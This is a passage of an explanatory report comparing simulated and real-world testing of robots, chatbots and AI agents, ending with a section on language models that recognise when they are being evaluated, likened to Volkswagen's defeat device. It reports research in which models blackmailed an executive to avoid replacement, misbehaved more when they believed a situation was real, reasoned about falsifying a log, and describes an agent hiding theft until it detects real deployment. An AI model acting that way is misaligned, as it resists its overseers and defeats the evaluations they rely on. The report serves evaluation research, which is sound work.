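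With five policies and a correlation (r) of 0.90 between simulated and real success rates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. With three policies, the interval can't be calculated because its formula divides by zero. Even if simulated and real success rates were unrelated, three policies would produce an r above 0.9 about one time in seven. A team that measured an r of 0.92 would need about 38 policies to show that the true value is probably above 0.85.

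The formula also treats the policies as independent random samples from a larger group, but researchers test whatever policies are available, and many are related. Four of the five in the PolaRiS study belong to the π0 family, and one of those is an early version of another. The five policies' results probably provide less information than results from five unrelated policies would.

More runs of the same policies do not solve this problem, but they do make each success rate more precise. In SimFoundry's Store Marker task, π0 succeeded in 12 of 25 real runs and π0.5 in 15. The difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of 14 points, so it could be due to chance, and a simulator that ranks the two policies in the same order could still be wrong about which is better at this task.

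Researchers can get more data points by testing each policy under several conditions, but this can make r misleading. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. Its simulated and real success rates were also close to each other. But mixing easy and hard conditions can produce a high r even if the simulator ranks the policies wrongly, as in this invented example:

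| Condition | Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard | B | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Policy A does better on real hardware in both conditions, but policy B scores higher in simulation both times. Yet r is 0.95, because both policies do much worse in the hard condition, in simulation and in reality. Anyone choosing between policies should calculate r and the rank violation separately for each condition.

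### Choosing a policy and approving one

The robot studies reasonably support using a simulator to choose among policies trained on similar data, on tasks where someone has already compared simulation with reality. On each of SimFoundry's seven tasks, choosing the policy with the highest simulated score would have yielded the best real policy or one within 8 percentage points of it. But always choosing π0.5 would have done at least as well without any simulation, because π0.5 was best or tied for best on the real version of every task. A better test of the simulator would include more tasks on which different policies win.

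Approving a policy for use requires knowing its actual success rate, and the simulated rate can be wrong in either direction. SimFoundry's simulated rates were far too low for policies trained on real demonstrations of the harder tasks, but too high for a policy trained on 13 simulated tasks, which succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 46% in reality. Applying the same correction to every policy would therefore make one of these errors worse. The team would need some real runs of a new policy to correct its simulated rate.

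Success rates also leave out much of what matters for safety. A robot that stops before reaching a pan and one that knocks the pan off the stove both fail the task, but only the second might burn someone. To check whether a simulator predicts dangerous failures, researchers would have to record how each run failed and compare how often each kind of failure occurs in simulation and on real hardware.

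Two studies also tested policies on new tasks. The 2026 comparison of three simulators replaced a banana in REALM with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. This suggests that rankings can survive small changes to a task, although all of these runs were in simulation. SimFoundry's developers tested three policies, in simulation and in reality, on seven tasks for which the policies had no simulated training data. The success rates were 7 to 16 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality. The best and worst policies were 12 points apart in simulation but 3 points apart on the real robot.

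Trusting a simulator on tasks that involve physical processes it wasn't tested on is even riskier. Jain and colleagues tested only rigid objects and note that current simulators have trouble with soft materials and complicated contact. A good result with cups and blocks is therefore little reason to trust the same simulator for folding laundry.

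## Simulated users and real people

Unlike the cups and drawers a robot handles, which respond according to the laws of physics, people who use a chatbot choose what to tell it and may misread or ignore its advice. Replaying single replies doesn't capture this behavior. To test whole conversations, developers need either real people or a user simulator, and the simulator can itself cause a mismatch, as the simulated driver did in the truck's J-turn.

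### A medical trial of chatbots

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports the results of a randomised trial by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a crippling headache on a night out. The 1,298 UK participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

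The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, and had another language model play the patient. VentureBeat reports these results from the preprint:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7% |
| Person without a chatbot | 47.0% |
| Person with a chatbot | at most 34.5% |

Both artificial tests predicted the wrong direction of effect. The chatbots' own answers suggested that access to one would roughly double the control group's success rate, and the simulated patients also did better than the control group. Real people did worse with a chatbot than without one, and were no better at choosing the right level of care. With a chatbot, they chose correctly 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the chatbots alone.

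In the published figures, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. At most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. So GPT-4o named relevant conditions less often in conversation, and participants left out about half of those it did name.

People often left out important details. One participant with a gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where it hurt, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Their wording also affected the advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, two participants described the same bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. GPT-4o correctly advised the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to get help immediately, but suggested that the other, who wrote of a "terrible headache", rest in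 a dark room.

The second loss occurred because people had to pick the right condition from several. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average and participants adopted 1.33, about a third of which were correct.

The researchers had told the simulated patients to use everyday language, keep their messages short, and not add symptoms or use medical knowledge. But these instructions couldn't remove what the language model had learned about medicine, so it may still have picked out the important symptoms and recognised the right diagnosis when the chatbot suggested it.

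The participants were acting out an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms differently. The chatbots dated from 2024 and ran without the standing instructions a medical product would have. A newer model that asks where it hurts could avoid some of the first loss. However, *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by one of the trial's researchers, says that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. The trial compared all the tests on the same scenarios and models, so it is stronger evidence about the tests than about today's chatbots.

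### Written tests and laboratory work

Two studies of novices in biology also had different results depending on what the participants had to do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised participants' accuracy on written questions and computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not increase the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, though those with access tended to get further. The study suggests that a demonstration may teach practical skills better than text does.

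Few people in either group of the laboratory study finished, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless. If 5 of 100 people finished without AI and 10 of 100 with it, the rate would double, but the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The two studies also used different tasks, so nobody can use them to calculate what laboratory gain to expect from a given gain on a written test. They do show that a developer can't assume the two gains will be similar.

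### Replacing the simulated customer with people

The closest equivalent to a track test of a user simulator comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the customer's instructions to 451 people instead. They kept the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, and the same 165 tasks, and collected three human conversations per task. They then ran the tasks with 31 simulators.

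The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. A company relying on the simulator with the highest rate would expect 22% of requests to fail, but 36% failed with people. With four models specially trained to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models made the tasks harder because they followed the complicated instructions badly, not because they behaved realistically.

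The simulated customers also wrote differently. These are the shares of customer messages with each feature:

| Feature | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, made a mistake with the login and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. People were also blunter when the agent made a mistake. One repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent change the wrong booking.

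Real customers also take longer to explain what they want. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that people revealed 56% of their request in the first message, while ordinary language models playing customers revealed much more. A third of the people's later messages only repeated what they had already said. An agent that loses track of a request when it arrives in pieces would therefore look better in simulation than with real customers.

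Some simulated customers break the rules of the test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether they reveal information too early, invent facts about their account or end the conversation too soon. Each of these errors changes the task, even though the scoring program stays the same. Evaluators can find them without human data, but a simulator that follows every rule may still behave nothing like a person.

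### When the average matches and the parts do not

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and human customers on tasks of varying difficulty. They ran each retail task from τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted these tasks with the same agent.

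To measure agreement, they take the difference between the simulated and human success rates at each level and average its size:

average gap = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level × |human rate − simulated rate|)

Because of how the team chose the tasks, the simulated success rate over all six levels is exactly 50%. Speakers of Standard American English had an overall success rate of 50.6%, although the gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 percentage points across the levels. The overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled, as they did in the truck's stopping distance.

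For all US participants, the simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time and the simulated customers never did. Part of that difference comes from how the team selected the tasks. A task that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks would probably have succeeded if the team had rerun the simulation. Selection is a less likely explanation for the tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, where people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could change the results considerably.

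The gap also depended on who the customer was:

| US participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

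The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The group in the last row had only 22 members, so its success rate is less certain. Differences between the younger participants in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A company could not correct its simulated success rate with one factor for everyone, because the right correction depends on its mix of customers.

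An agent's success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. With the agent unchanged, the rate over all the retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulated customers, a difference of several percentage points between their results may come entirely from the customers.

### How good is the human reference?

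These human success rates contain errors, as measurements from a test car do. The participants were following a script for a small payment. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone in 28 of the conversations with people and 18 of the simulated ones, and the agent alone in 11 and 22 respectively. Some of the human mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, would also happen in a real shop. But a participant can forget to ask for the second item on the script, whereas a real customer who doesn't ask for something usually doesn't want it. The human success rate in these studies may therefore be lower than the rate in deployment.

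Zhou and colleagues' data could be biased in the opposite direction. They used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well enough. This screening removes careless participants, though some real customers are careless.

The program that scores the tasks is another source of error. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it scored as successes. Some participants may not have noticed a wrong entry in the database, so their judgement isn't always more accurate. Still, a simulator can match the program's success rate exactly without predicting how many customers would be satisfied.

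Zhou and colleagues recruited three separate groups of people, so they could estimate how much human results vary. Across five levels of difficulty, the groups differed by an average of 8.1 points. This is the equivalent of run-to-run scatter in a test car, and no simulator can be expected to do much better. GPT-4o came close, with a gap of 9.6 points, although its writing style was among the least human. A simulated customer can therefore make the task about as hard as a person would, even when its writing doesn't resemble a person's.

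### A simulated business and a real shop

Even the human customers in τ-bench pursue goals set by a script, whereas customers of a real business have their own aims, which may include taking advantage of the agent.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, developed Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. In the original version, a formula calculates how much customers buy, so the agent never talks to them. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year.

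In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* lists the agent's tools, which included web search, notes, price controls and a way to message customers on Anthropic's Slack.

The shop lost money. Employees used the chat to talk the agent into discounts, and Anthropic says they goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The original simulation represented customers with a demand formula, so they bought more when the price fell but couldn't argue for a lower price. It therefore couldn't have tested whether the agent would give in to such arguments, however accurate the formula was.

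For the second phase, the companies switched to a newer model, revised the instructions, added tools and put a second AI agent in charge as "CEO". The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Business improved, but the companies made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. An engineer who fitted new tyres and springs to a test car at the same time would have the same problem.

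Project Vend also differed from an ordinary deployment, because its customers worked for an AI company, knew that the shop was an experiment and had fun testing its limits. Most shoppers would probably push less, though a few fraudsters might push harder. The companies didn't run matching trials with the same model, goods and prices in the simulation and the shop, so there is no measure of how much the two differed. They could get one by adding simulated customers who haggle, adjusting them until the simulation reproduces the losses of the first phase, and then checking whether it predicts the results of the second.

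### Fitting a simulator to human data

AI developers can respond to these mismatches as engineers do when the first version of a simulator is wrong. They can calibrate the simulated customer and validate it on new data.

Asking a simulated user to behave realistically made it more like real people in some ways but worse at predicting success rates with them. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the average gap in success rates between simulated and real users grew from 18 to 29 points.

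Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, fit their simulated customers to human conversations. Their system, CUE, learns to describe how a person behaves in a conversation, using roughly 170,000 conversations from other sources. It then generates new descriptions of the same kind, and a language model follows them when it plays the customer. The researchers checked the result against 483 of the human τ-bench conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. They had not used these conversations or any success rates in training, so this is validation in the engineering sense. The difference between simulated and human success rates was:

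| Language model playing the customer | Without a persona | With CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |

CUE helped one model, made little difference to another and made the third worse. It usually did better than other methods of adding a persona, but the plain version was often just as accurate. The study also shows why realism can't replace this check. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a rival method, PPol, made the simulated customers hardest to tell apart from people, yet the success rate was off by 22 points.

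CUE can also imitate a specific person when given that person's whole conversation. This is an easier test, since the simulator already has the behaviour it is supposed to reproduce. It still predicted poorly which conversations would fail, with a best score of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Some of the error is unavoidable, because the agent itself may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

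In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator more directly, using human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote each message. They rewarded the simulator for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as changing its requirements halfway through. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82% to 84% when leading general-purpose models played the customer. With every simulator trained for that role, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people.

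That looks like a big improvement, but the human rate needs checking because it is identical to the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap for the general-purpose models comes from comparing two different agents, and the specially trained simulators may be making the tasks too hard.

Fitted simulators still differ from people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found that UserLM-2.0, a newer trained simulator, came closest to people in how gradually it revealed a request. But people used 40% fewer words for each part of their request than any simulator in the study. Most trained simulators also sent far more empty messages than people did, a sign that they were losing track of the task.

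A simulator can help find faults even if it can't predict a success rate, because it only has to provoke some of the failures that real users would. To predict the rate, it would have to provoke them about as often as real users do. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated patients, which the team based on real conversations and local staff checked. The tests exposed unsafe answers that developers could fix before real patients saw them. The team still recommends monitoring the chatbots in use, because real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

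### Whether the ranking of agents survives

A developer choosing between two agents could tolerate a simulator that overstates success rates by 15 points, provided it does so equally for both. In the robot studies, rankings were sometimes right even when success rates were far off. The τ-bench studies can't show whether simulated customers also rank agents correctly, because Zhou, Seshadri, Kantharuban and their colleagues each tested only one agent with real people. When Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with a second agent, their ranking of the simulators by how human they were stayed much the same, but that doesn't show whether the simulators would rank the agents correctly.

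The known differences between people and simulated customers could easily reverse a ranking of agents. Take two invented agents. Agent A does very well when the customer's first message contains everything it needs, and agent B copes better when something is missing:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a complete first message | 90% | 80% |
| Success with an incomplete first message | 40% | 70% |
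| Simulated customers (90% complete) | 85% | 79% |
| Real customers (50% complete) | 65% | 75% |

Agent A scores higher in the simulation, although agent B would serve real customers better. The company could correct this without showing either agent to a customer, by counting what share of first messages in its existing records are complete and weighting the two kinds of simulated conversation to match. This gives 65% for agent A and 75% for agent B. The correction works only if simulated customers are accurate within each group, and only for differences that someone has thought to count, so it would not have revealed the employees who wanted cheap tungsten cubes.

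Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that rankings can be stable, at least among simulators. They trained an agent in three ways and tested each version with nine simulated users that were not used in training. The scores varied between simulated users, but the three versions ranked in the same order with all nine, and the version trained with GPT-5.5 as its user came last. That makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the quirks of one simulator. But all nine are language models, and if they share a habit, such as answering every question patiently, they could all be wrong in the same way.

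Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, testing three agents on 50 tasks with three people per task would take only about 70 hours of participants' time. With 150 conversations per agent, the test would reliably detect only fairly large differences, but it would have a good chance of detecting a reversal like the one between agents A and B.

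## When the tested system recognises the test

Many diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in model years 2009 to 2015 behaved differently when they were being tested. Their engine software recognised the laboratory emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only during it. The earlier vehicle comparisons are based on the assumption that cars do not do this. Language models can also recognise many tests, although nobody programs them to, and some then behave differently.

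### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

To check a car's emissions in a laboratory, regulators put its drive wheels on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver then follows a published pattern of speeds. The main US pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the software's method from the engine computer's code and from technical documents that car tuners trade online. The method centred on a switch with the misleading name "acoustic condition", which worked like this:

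1. When the engine started, the software turned the switch on if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits, as they nearly always were.
2. It then compared the distance travelled with up to ten stored profiles, most of which closely followed an official test. At every moment, each profile had a lower and an upper limit for the distance.
3. When the car went outside a profile's limits, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the trip.
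4. Once it had ruled out every profile, it turned the switch off, and the engine changed to its settings for the road.

From 2009, three of the profiles also included a steering check. If the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled the profile out, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering.

Volkswagen's software treated every trip as a test until it had evidence to the contrary. If it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car only kept its emissions low for longer, but the opposite mistake could have made the car fail the test. The detector could therefore be inaccurate overall, as long as it almost never mistook a test for ordinary driving.

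US law calls such a mechanism a defeat device. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406.

### Measurements on the road

A team at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on public roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team measured the exhaust with portable instruments on five routes in California. The state's regulator also ran two of the cars on a dynamometer. The project received only about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

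The US limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Relative to that limit, the cars emitted:

| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times |
| Third car, with urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on a hilly rural route |

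WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the makers of the two worst cars. Hills and traffic can raise emissions, so engineers would expect some difference from laboratory results. But the road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engines used at the start of the laboratory test.

The size of the gap depended on the driving conditions. The Volkswagen with urea injection averaged six times the emissions limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Tests run only under those conditions would have missed the problem.

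The road measurements revealed a gap but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation, and that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its notice of violation on 18 September, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

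European officials were already preparing an on-road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of its European data came from members of the working group that was adding road measurements to the approval process. The European road test allows a margin above the laboratory limit. Some margin is reasonable, because portable instruments have errors and traffic differs on every trip. If US regulators had let cars emit twice the limit on the road, both Volkswagens would still have failed on all five routes. But a margin leaves room for milder cheating, since under that rule a car that emits half the limit in the laboratory could emit four times as much on the road and still pass.

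### Why more laboratory runs would not have helped

The Volkswagen with the trap made two laboratory runs, which averaged 0.022 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.006. The formula that Chrstos and Grygier used for the Taurus gives a 95% interval that extends 0.054 grams per kilometre either side of the mean, which is more than the limit. With ten runs and the same scatter, the interval would extend 0.004 either side.

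Engineers would then have been almost certain that the car emitted about half the limit. That was true in the laboratory, but on the road the same car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much. Every laboratory run followed a pattern that the software recognised, so every run had the same error and more repeats could not reveal it.

Changing the test is more useful. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames the scandal on regulators' use of a single, precisely defined test, which made cheating easy to program. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through the European test pattern and then through two variants whose speeds differed from it by less than 15 km/h. One variant changed nitrogen oxide emissions by about 24 milligrams per kilometre. The other raised them by 404 milligrams per kilometre, to 3.24 times the original amount. The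 car emitted less carbon dioxide in that variant, which means it burned less fuel, so a harder-working engine is unlikely to explain the increase.

Rewording an AI test can help in the same way, but only if it changes the feature the system uses to recognise a test. Contag and colleagues mention Cadillacs from the early 1990s whose engines ran differently when the air conditioning was on. Regulators tested with the air conditioning off, so changing the speed pattern would not have revealed the difference.

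### A defeat device that nobody installed

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the idea to AI. By Ferrara's definition, an AI system contains a defeat device if three things are true:

- Some feature of its inputs distinguishes tests from real use.
- The system behaves differently depending on that feature, and nobody discloses this.
- The difference makes its test results better than its performance in real use.

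A developer can deliberately make the tested system differ from the deployed one. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. The version Meta released to the public was different. Ferrara argues that training can also produce a defeat device unintentionally.

The legal term implies wrongdoing, which fits poorly when nobody intended the behaviour. Its definition is still useful because it separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same poses no problem for evaluators. Most available measurements concern recognition, which is much easier to study.

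### How well language models recognise tests

Researchers usually show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They summarise the answers as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure systematically how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

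Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The scores depended on the wording of the questions, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. That is more than half the difference between the best and worst models, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one recognises tests better than the other.

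When six models judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers wrongly called the sessions tests. Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspicious, and a model that never considers the possibility during normal work might not notice the same clues.

An AUROC can also make a model look harmless when it isn't. Take an invented model that finds proof in 10% of real conversations that they are real, perhaps because they mention events too recent for the test's designers to have known about. It can only guess about everything else. Its AUROC is:

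0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55

A model that is barely better than guessing at telling tests from real conversations could still misbehave in a tenth of its real conversations and never in a test, if it misbehaves only when it is certain that a conversation is real. Volkswagen's software could likewise keep the emissions controls fully on whenever it could not rule out a test. Evaluators who worry about a model that deliberately hides bad behaviour should therefore also measure how often it can be certain that a situation is real.

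### What models write about being tested

Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The share of safety tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

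Such remarks have already made some safety tests unusable. According to the system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't write this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models for a similar reason. Declining was sensible, but it left Anthropic with less evidence about the most important behaviour.

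A fall in the number of remarks about the test is hard to interpret. In one scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model has to decide whether to falsify a log. Between the end of the ability training and release, the share of runs with reasoning about oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about the test.

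### Blackmail in scenarios that the model called real

One of Anthropic's experiments seems to show that models behave worse when they believe a situation is real. *Agentic misalignment* describes a scenario in which a model working as an email agent at an invented company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

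For 500 runs with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a notice that the model was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment and should first consider which. The results were:

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

This does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Anthropic did not assign the belief, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A run that was already heading towards blackmail might have called the situation real to justify it. Something else could also have affected both the statement and the action, as in this invented example:

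| Type of run | Runs | State that it's a test | Blackmail rate, whatever they state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 100 | 90 | 5% |
| Hasty reasoning | 100 | 20 | 60% |

Here the stated belief has no effect on blackmail. The blackmail rate is still 54% in runs where the model states that the situation is real and 15% in runs where it states that the situation is a test, because most of the careful runs are among the latter.

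The notice provides better evidence of cause, because Anthropic decided which runs contained it. Between 16% and 30% of all runs with the notice ended in blackmail, depending on what happened in the runs where the model did not say whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Without the notice, the rate was 86% when the model faced only replacement and 96% when it also had a conflicting goal. Making the model consider whether it was in a test therefore seems to have reduced blackmail a great deal. But the notice also told the model to think before acting, which may have had its own effect.

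None of these percentages estimates how often a deployed model would blackmail someone. Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments, and few real situations would leave an agent with blackmail as its only option.

### Changing the model's internal signal

To test cause more directly, researchers can change a model's internal sense of being tested and leave the prompt alone. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Heidari and colleagues compared the activations for 16 pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated:

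direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

They then checked whether new prompts lay towards the "test" or the "real" end of this direction. In six open models, the best layer separated questions from a standard honesty test from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of the models' answers showed no sign of recognising a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. Searching answers for remarks about being tested can therefore miss a distinction that exists inside the model. But test questions differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

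The team then steered four of the models by pushing their activations along the direction as the models wrote their answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score for remarks about being tested rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Pushing the other way had little effect, because there were few remarks to remove. The experiment shows that the signal can affect what a model writes about tests, but the team did not measure whether the models behaved worse.

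Other experiments have measured behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. In 2026 Anthropic included an experiment of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, suppressing signals related to tests and monitoring made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. If that is right, evaluators can't apply one correction factor to all of a model's test results, because recognising a test affects some behaviours more than others.

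Steering may also change more than the model's sense of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering one open model towards flattery increased how often it recognised tests by about as much as steering it towards scheming. A model may recognise a test because it is good at working out what people want, and may then misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it. In that case, the test would overstate the danger in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that anyone who bases a safety claim on a benchmark should specify which kind of awareness they measured.

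Contag and colleagues established what Volkswagen's software did by finding the switch in its code. A language model has no labelled switch, so researchers have to infer from examples how the model recognises a test, and they may find only some of the cues it uses.

### Safe tests and dangerous opportunities

Some AI safety researchers argue that better tests can never fully solve this problem, because of what they call the safe-to-dangerous shift. Before releasing a model that might have harmful aims, a developer wants evidence that it won't do anything catastrophic. They reason that the developer must prevent the model from causing serious harm during the test, but a useful deployment must give it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. A capable model could look for signs that it has this power and misbehave only when it finds them.

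Suppose an agent can make payments, which go to a simulated bank in the test but move real money in deployment. The developer can copy the bank's web page and confirmation emails. But the agent might check whether a supplier really shipped the goods, and the developer can't anticipate every check. The agent needs to identify only one real situation in which theft would be worthwhile.

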